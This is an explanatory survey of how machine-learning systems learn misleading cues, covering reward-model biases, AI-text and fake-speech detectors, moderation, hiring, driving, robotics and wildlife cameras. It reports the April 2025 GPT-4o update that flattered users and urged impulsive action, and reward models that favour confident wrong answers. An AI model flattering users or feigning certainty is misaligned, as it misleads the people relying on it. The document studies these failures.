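Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts this perfectly scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training on this reward, then with β = 1 it will give the longer one as often as people choose it. With β = 0.1, the longer answer is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the shorter one, so the chatbot gives it 98% of the time. Training has greatly amplified a slight preference in the labels, so people with simple questions get long answers.

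### Length, lists, jargon and confidence

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested which features sway these judges. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were rewrites. They showed 100 pairs per feature to four reward models, to three language models that developers also use as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and to people, with three people judging each pair.

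The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The three graders chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

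Across all features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because three other people might have chosen differently when the two answers were close.

The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may be more common in good answers, in which case the labels were fine and the reward models learned the wrong feature.

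Reward models can be biased towards long answers or short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one, so it was probably responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

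All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot on these scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it is guessing, and users can't tell which answers are guesses.

Suppressing one cue can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. Confidence and accuracy didn't change when the researchers trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. They think the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Accuracy may have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work something out.

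### The order of the answers

Longer or more confident answers are sometimes better, but the order in which a grader receives two answers has no bearing on their quality. Researchers can therefore test for position bias by swapping the answers. A sound grader should prefer the same answer in either order.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed which one the judge preferred in 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. These figures include random inconsistency as well as any bias towards a position, because a judge that chose at random would change its preference half the time.

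The direction of the bias can also change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model mostly favoured the second. The table covers only cases in which a model chose the same position both times.

| Grader | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times |
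|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

A correction based on the position bias measured on one task could therefore increase the bias on another. It is safer to run each comparison twice, once in each order, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

A capable grader can identify the relevant difference between two papers, yet its choice can still depend on the order in which they are presented. For *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers planted methodological flaws in machine-learning papers and asked models to choose between the original and the altered version. Models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time, according to a second model. If a conference used such a grader to compare submissions,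 their order could decide which ones lost out.

Some tests find only small effects. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), graders ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of coming first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. The longer answer won 53.7% of comparisons.

Some of the larger figures may also result from how they were measured. To save time, evaluators sometimes look only at the probabilities a grader assigns to the first word of its reply, without letting it write the reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two methods on 924 pairs for which the grader would not have started its reply with a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 89.7% of these pairs when only the first word's probabilities were used, and in 47.5% when the grader wrote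 its reply.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People seeking personal advice were probably most at risk. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

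The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

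If the explanation is right, the labels were part of the problem. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at that moment, whether or not it was good for them, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups perfectly would still reward some flattery.

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the new signal also rewarded user approval, so the score was inflated. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because the user data looked good. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns like the testers' block a release.

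### Who gets accused of using AI?

Many early detectors of AI-written text relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their texts have low perplexity. Texts by people who know fewer English words also have low perplexity.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL English exam essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary more native-like in the TOEFL essays and simpler in the US essays. The table shows how often, on average, the detectors attributed the essays to AI.

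| Essays | Original | With changed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| US eighth grade | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a teacher who tried several detectors could have accused almost any of these writers.

The fall to 11.8% is strong evidence that the detectors responded to vocabulary, because ChatGPT had edited those essays and a detector that recognised AI writing should have flagged them more often. The rise to 56.7% is weaker evidence. ChatGPT had edited those essays too, so some of the flags may have been correct. The two groups of writers also differed in age and topic, which could explain part of the original gap.

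Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided both problems by using human editors. They ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. The table shows false positives among texts from 2018 to 2022, most of which predate ChatGPT's release.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
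| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing the texts reduced false positives for MAGE, as expected if it reacts to non-native style. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more texts after editing, so they may react to the polish of academic English instead. Log-rank flagged every text, which suggests a badly chosen threshold, and its results don't show whether it is sensitive to style.

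One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts. The results don't obviously favour the company, since its editing sometimes made an accusation more likely.

Commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports error rates near zero for Pangram, while open-source detectors misjudged up to 78% of human texts. When the research institute Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 human-written passages, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms and Originality.ai raised 19, according to The Decoder. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, and the test did not focus on non-native writers.

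The companies have published their own figures for that group:

- GPTZero says its current version flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. Those essays have been public since 2023, so its developers could have adjusted the detector to them. It also reports no false positives among 10,402 other student essays, some of them by English learners.
- Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.032% for non-native writers and 0.01% in general.
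- Turnitin found no significant bias in texts of at least 300 words. Pangram gives Turnitin's rates as 1.4% for non-native and 1.3% for native writers.

At a false-positive rate of 1.4%, Turnitin would flag 14 of every 1,000 honest essays by non-native writers, compared with 13 by native writers. The bias has almost gone, but writers in both groups would still be falsely accused. However, The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* describes a study in PeerJ Computer Science in which detectors flagged non-native authors' abstracts more often, and the most accurate tool had the largest bias.

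False-positive rates also depend on how an institution uses a detector. Pangram and GPTZero can label an essay "mixed" as well as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for the "AI" verdict on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Applicants also submit several essays each, which raises their chance of being wrongly flagged. If a detector flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant with five essays has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

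Non-native writers may be more likely to have a person or a tool correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of light edits and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Both detectors missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been "humanized", or altered further to disguise them. A student who openly polishes a draft could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to cheat.

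Autistic writers have also reported being falsely accused of using AI. For *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. Low perplexity does not explain the difference, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity. But the forums also differed in topic, and results from a 2019 detector are poor evidence about current detectors.

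### Identity words and dialect in content moderation

Abusive comments often name the group they attack. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of neutral identity words in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of the posts containing these words as hate speech. A model trained on data like these can learn that the word "gay" is a sign of hate. Even if every label is correct, this cue will mislead the model when someone uses the word to write about their own life.

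In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services on two datasets, HateXplain and ToxiGen. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and the hatred in it is mostly implied.

| Service | Harmless HateXplain posts flagged | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged | Hateful ToxiGen texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
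| OpenAI | 41.1% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's 33.2% does not fit the accuracy of 70.3% that the researchers also report. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy would imply that the service missed about 54%.)

These rates depend on the threshold above which a text counts as hateful, and each platform can choose its own. Google's Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC was 0.829, which means it scored the hateful text higher in about 83% of pairs of one hateful and one harmless text. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more of the hateful texts.

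The researchers isolated the effect of the identity words by replacing only those words with words for the dominant group. For most minorities, harmless sentences got higher hate scores on average when they mentioned the minority. The effect was largest for "gay", which raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was small for women and Black people, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

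The same shortcut can let abuse through. When a text insults a group without naming it, the cue is missing, and positive words such as "lucky" or "brave" made the services even more likely to judge the text harmless. The filter can therefore remove posts by members of these groups while leaving up some of the insults against them.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that typical features of African American English correlate more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of White-aligned English do. They also cite evidence that human moderators' stereotypes influence the labels. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may read a friendly greeting as an insult, and a model trained on that label will then flag similar greetings.

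Swapping words or adding harmless examples can reveal or weaken the link between "gay" and hate, because everyone agrees that those examples are harmless. People may not agree on which posts written in a dialect are harmless. If the same annotators label the test data, removing a Black user's harmless post will count as a correct decision. Developers would need people who know the dialect to relabel the posts.

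Hartmann and colleagues checked a sample of errors by hand and attributed 1% to 7% of the false alarms to dialect, depending on the service. That share also depends on how much African American English the test data contained, so it does not show how often the services flag the dialect. The services may have changed since the audit.

### Bookshelves, glasses and past hiring decisions

Some employers ask applicants to record a video, which software uses to rate their personality. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested one such product from Retorio, a Munich start-up. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that a bookshelf in the background improved the result and that glasses also changed the personality assessment. Such details could therefore affect who gets an interview.

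Researchers at the University of Cambridge built *Personality Machine*, a public demonstration that lets users watch their scores change with the lighting, a pair of glasses or an image filter. It illustrates a weakness of this type of software, but the scores come from the researchers' own tool, not from a product that employers use.

Both tests are counterfactual edits, so they are good evidence that the software reacts to irrelevant cues, but they don't show where the reaction came from. Bookshelves might, by chance, have been more common in the training videos of highly rated people. Or, if the labels were viewers' impressions of personality, the viewers may have thought people with books looked more conscientious. More varied backgrounds in the training data would help in the first case, but in the second the developers would need a better measure of personality than viewers' impressions.

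Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that preferred men and inferred gender from the names of women's colleges. The labels were clearly at fault, because the tool learned from past human decisions. An ordinary test would not catch this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications applied for jobs in the past, and recruiters hired 30 of the men and 15 of the women. A rule that ranks every man above every woman predicts these decisions with an AUC of 0.61. A rule based on qualifications gets 0.5, because the applicants were equally qualified. The biased rule therefore scores higher on the test, even though it ranks women last despite their equal qualifications.

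Deleting the applicant's gender would not solve the problem if colleges, clubs or hobbies reveal it. A model may also be able to infer race from how someone writes. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked them to judge the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

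The researchers call this prejudice covert because the same models could be quite positive about Black people when a prompt named the group. A company that tested for bias only by changing an applicant's stated race might miss it. To detect it, the company would have to change the dialect and keep the qualifications the same. The experiments used short texts and hypothetical decisions, so they do not show how many real applicants have lost a job this way.

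## How do learned context cues fail in driving, robotics and wildlife cameras?

A fixed wildlife camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a model can learn to recognise the place instead of the animal. In driving and robotics, the model's actions also change what its cameras record next, so a shortcut that works on recordings can fail once the model is in control.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

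Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. Each camera records its own mix of species. If most pictures from one waterhole show coyotes, the waterhole becomes a cue for "coyote", much as the hospital became a cue for pneumonia.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse a model does in new places. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, labeled with 15 kinds of animal. They trained networks on pictures from ten cameras, then tested them on pictures from the same cameras on other days and on pictures from nine other cameras. The table leaves out pictures without animals.

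| Input | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the difference. The background is a plausible cause, because cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. But cropping also more than halved the error at familiar places, where the background should have helped. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a cropped picture shows the animal in more detail, which could explain much of the improvement.

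Even with cropped images, error more than doubled at new locations. The crops still contained some background, and the cameras also differed in lighting and angle, so the experiment shows a large transfer failure but not how much of it comes from a background shortcut. Researchers could test this by pasting the same animal onto different backgrounds.

Finding an animal transferred much better than naming it. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed using a general detector to find the animal and a second model, trained on a smaller set of local pictures, to name the species. This is now the usual design, according to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026).

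Current wildlife-camera systems can do well at new places. Fergus tested three related models on 1,850 British pictures from volunteers who had no pictures in his training archive. All three were right about 90% of the time when he counted broad labels such as "squirrel" as correct. He also cites an older study by Schneider and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at familiar places to 68.7% at new ones. The two studies used different species and labels, so comparing their results does not measure progress.

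Results still vary widely from one camera to the next. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology, on 546 camera traps. The model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them but reached only 50% to 80% at another 162, even though the researchers gave it a list of expected species.

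Retraining the model on a camera's own earlier pictures can make it worse. For 20 of the cameras, simple retraining lowered average accuracy on later pictures from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method, which changed fewer of the model's parameters and gave rare species more weight, raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small number of pictures of some species and to seasonal changes in animals and backgrounds, which can make a place unfamiliar to the model even if the camera doesn't move.

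Errors matter more when a prediction triggers an action. Some traps in New Zealand arm themselves only when a model recognises a target predator, so a model that relied on the background could arm a trap for a protected animal. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing models at sites they were not trained on before relying on them in the field.

### Learning to brake from the brake light

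Behavioural cloning is one way to build a self-driving car: record what human drivers see and do, and train a network to predict the driver's action from the camera images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how this can go wrong with a hypothetical car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

1. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver brakes.
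2. Braking turns on the dashboard light.
3. In the following images, the light is on and the driver is still braking.
4. The network learns to brake when the light is on.
5. The rule works on new recordings, because the human driver has already turned on the light.
6. When the network drives, the light is off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light is on. The car hits the pedestrian.

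Suppose an hour of driving contains 36,000 images, ten per second, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each. This rule is wrong only on the first image of each braking period and the first image after it. That makes 200 errors, so the rule is 99.4% accurate, yet a car that follows it will never start to brake.

Testing the network on recordings from another city would not expose the problem, because brake lights work the same way there. To expose it, the network has to drive, at least in a simulator.

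*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

The "do" means someone switches the light on by hand, which gives the driver no reason to brake. In the invented hour, the first probability is 2,900 / 3,000 = 97% and the second is 3,000 / 36,000 = 8%. The pedestrian is the confounder because this hazard explains both why the light is on and why the driver keeps braking.

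Covering the dashboard would fix this example, but a network that receives several recent images can still infer from them what the driver was just doing and predict more of the same. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

### Better on recordings, worse at the wheel

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simple simulations and video games. In Pong, they added a small symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous action. Networks trained with the symbol predicted the player's next action on held-back recordings better than networks trained without it, but scored lower when they played the game. Because the symbol was the only difference, this is good evidence that the networks trained with it had learned to copy the previous action.

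They also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Wang and colleagues gave one of two networks information about the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of the same problem. It fits, but distribution shift could also explain it. Once the network makes a small steering error, the car's recent path may look unlike any path in the human recordings, which could worsen the network's driving even if it had not learned to copy. The collision figures also varied a lot.

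They propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Letting it act is difficult on public roads, where a bad choice of inputs could cause a crash.

### Cars that do not start again

A network trained to copy human drivers can also fail to move when a traffic light turns green. When a human driver has stopped at a red light, the car will almost certainly still be stationary a moment later, so a network that receives the car's speed can learn not to accelerate when the speed is zero.

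Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, observed this in a driving simulator and called it the inertia problem. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving. The share of trips that ended with the car stuck rose with the amount of training data. Extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of stopped cars staying stopped, which strengthens the correlation.

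To partly fix this, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of when to move. The table shows how often the car completed its trip in a new town with new weather.

| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Moderate | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The gain from speed prediction was largest on empty roads. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) suggests this may be because the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stuck car to start again, and an empty road provides no such prompt. The gain may not come entirely from fewer stuck cars, since speed prediction may also have improved driving in other ways. Some cars still got stuck with speed prediction, and a few did with the later repair from 2023.

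### The fatal test crash in Tempe

Developers can also write assumptions about context into a system by hand. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned each object a likely goal based on its label and location. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, so this failure was designed in rather than learned.

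However, that rule may not have been decisive, because the system never labeled the woman a pedestrian. Another rule, which probably mattered more, made the software stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
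| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The woman was crossing the lanes the whole time, but the software treated her as stationary after each new label and, when a label lasted, predicted that she would move with the traffic. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her observed speed, even away from a crosswalk.

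It is unclear whether a learned shortcut caused the changing labels, because the timeline doesn't show which features led to each one. She was walking beside a bicycle in the dark, which could have confused a classifier for several reasons.

The system determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed not to use emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and relied on the human operator to take over. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

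Uber later changed the software to take an object's earlier positions into account. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's own estimate that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The estimate covers several changes at once, so it does not show how much any one rule contributed. Still, the revision illustrates an advantage of handwritten rules, which engineers can find by reading the software and then rewrite.

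### Robots that act on the scene instead of the instruction

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One model can learn many tasks, but if the training data shows each task in only one setting, the model can identify the task from the setting and ignore the instruction.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a test of learned context cues with a real robot arm. In training, a banana always appeared with one camera position and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with another camera position and no tablecloth. In the test, both fruits were on the table, and the instruction named the one that had not appeared in that setting during training.

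A robot that had learned to reach for the banana whenever it detected a yellow tablecloth would do perfectly in the training settings and fail every trial of this test. The test is also more informative than moving the robot to a new room, because the fruits, camera positions and backgrounds are all familiar and only their combination is new. That makes ordinary distribution shift a less likely explanation for a failure. But each condition had only ten trials, so a robot that succeeded in eight could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

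A larger dataset does not necessarily help. With a thousand more demonstrations of the banana on the yellow tablecloth, the robot still wouldn't need the instruction, but a few with the fruits swapped would make it useful. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. It also describes studies in which the prompt had little effect when the scene already determined what the robot would do.

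Another option is to withhold the input that contains the cue. One system turns off the camera on the robot's wrist while the gripper is closed. Removing a camera permanently could make other tasks harder, such as picking up an object that the robot needs to see up close.

Moving the camera can also cause failures. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026) reports that robots trained on demonstrations overfit to the camera positions in those demonstrations and do much worse when the viewpoint changes. The problem is worst when the robot is out of view, because the model then has no visible reference point for the robot's position.

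This failure need not involve the same kind of shortcut as the tablecloth. If the camera moves ten centimetres to the left, a cup appears in a different part of the image, and the movement that used to reach it will miss. The model may have identified the right object but misjudged where it is. Giving the model the camera's position or a three-dimensional description of the scene addresses that problem, but would not stop it from using the tablecloth to choose the fruit.

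### Which camera took the photograph?

Camera cues can also be invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They found that these numbers contain traces of the camera and its settings, much like the scanner signatures in tissue slides. A simple classifier could predict the settings well above chance even when the researchers had covered 95% of each photograph. Encoders could no longer identify the subject of the covered photographs, so the classifier was probably not inferring the settings from what the photographs showed.

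In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why encoders learn these traces. People photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In a large public collection, for example, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An encoder that learns to match images with labels or captions can use such differences as cues.

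To test this, the researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class of images in ImageNet, a standard training collection. They varied how often the images in a class had its assigned setting. The more reliable this link between class and compression was, the more the trained networks relied on compression. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but was inflated on test images with the same artificial link.

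There is less evidence about cameras. In one study, researchers trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual, normal or stronger than usual. They had each encoder search for a photograph of the same subject taken with a different type of camera. Training with the stronger link made the results depend more on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph. Camera traces had therefore affected which pictures the encoder treated as similar.

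These traces do harm when the link between camera and subject changes. If a nature reserve's old cameras mostly photographed deer and its new ones mostly photograph foxes, a species classifier might mistake some other animals photographed by the old cameras for deer. Cropping to the animal might not help, since encoders can detect camera settings from a small part of the picture. The traces may do little harm if the link stays the same or doesn't exist. In networks trained on the original ImageNet images, compression had only a mild effect.

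Training on images with random colour changes, some of them blurred or turned grey, made networks less sensitive to these traces and raised their accuracy on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The accuracy gain may have another cause, because blurring and removing colour could also encourage a network to rely on shape, which is most of what a sketch contains. Reducing this sensitivity is not always desirable, because the networks most sensitive to compression were better at distinguishing generated images from real photographs.

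## What do fake-media detectors, security tools and drug-discovery models learn from how their datasets were built?

Many datasets store photographs as JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and generated pictures as PNG files, which keep every detail. A network can then tell the two apart by detecting compression, without finding any trace of the generator.

When developers obtain two classes of data in different ways, as in many early COVID-19 datasets, a model can learn to tell the classes apart by how they were obtained. This is harder to avoid in media forensics and drug discovery, where developers usually have to create or select one class themselves. For example, they generate fake voices with a speech synthesiser, or use a program to pick molecules that presumably do not bind to a protein.

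### Silence in fake speech

Fake-speech detectors can protect banks that identify customers by voice and courts that hear recordings as evidence. A detector that misses a fake may let a criminal into a customer's account, and one that rejects a genuine recording may lock the customer out.

Developers train many fake-speech detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset of genuine recordings and computer-generated speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silences, because their developers trim them from the training data.

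Studies in this field report the equal error rate (EER). This is the share of fakes a detector accepts when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine recordings. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it reached an EER of 15.1%.

Full detectors also seem to use the duration of silences. One detector's equal error rate rose from 7.4% on the original test recordings to 35.3% after the researchers trimmed the silences. But trimming also removes faint microphone noise, which is legitimate evidence because a synthesiser may not imitate it well. Müller and colleagues object only to the difference in duration.

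Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on the internal activity of WavLM Base, a newer speech network, with and without the silences in the recordings. They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The table shows the EER for one of the network's 12 layers.

| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
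|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

On ASVspoof, trimming silences from the test audio raised the error by 6.3 percentage points for the classifier trained with silences, but by 0.6 points for the one trained without them. The original error of 1.5% therefore made the classifier trained with silences look more accurate than it was. In the other layers, the increase for classifiers trained with silences was larger, up to 19.9 points.

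Silence explains much less of the failure on In-the-Wild. The cue is misleading there because the fakes tend to have longer opening silences, but trimming the silence from the test audio barely helped the classifier that had learned to use it. Trimming both the training and the test audio lowered the error to 15.1%, but with only 54 speakers in each class, chance could explain the improvement. Most of the error probably comes from unfamiliar synthesisers or recording conditions.

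Adding training data can strengthen the silence cue. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a later dataset, trimmed the silences in the test recordings but left them in the training recordings. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added these training recordings to those from 2019 and found that silence distinguished genuine from spoofed speech even better than it did in the 2019 recordings alone.

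The researchers also added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of test recordings. This raised one detector's error cost, which had been very low, to more than 40 times its original value. But that detector processes only about four seconds of audio, so the padding may sometimes have displaced the speech.

Video datasets can contain similar cues. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that videos with fake audio in the FakeAVCeleb dataset begin with a short silence that the real ones lack. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports a strong association between file size and label in another large dataset, so a program might identify many of its fakes from file size alone.

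### Speech from newer generators

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight detectors on speech from ten generators, most of them released in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29.0%, and four had rates of 47% or more. Sharma and Wang suggest that some detectors learned cues, such as silence, that are missing or reversed in the new data, but did not test this.

Their benchmark also has a construction flaw, because they added noise and compression only to the fake recordings. White noise lowered the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 17.4%, possibly because the detector could use the noise to identify fakes. The 26.7% on unprocessed recordings is therefore a fairer measure, though still a poor result.

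A fake-speech detector can stay accurate as the number of generators grows. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that one detector was right 95.5% of the time in a 2021 study and 94.5% in a 2026 study with many more generators, although it was only about 84% accurate on two families of generators. People's accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so they may be poor at catching a detector's false alarms.

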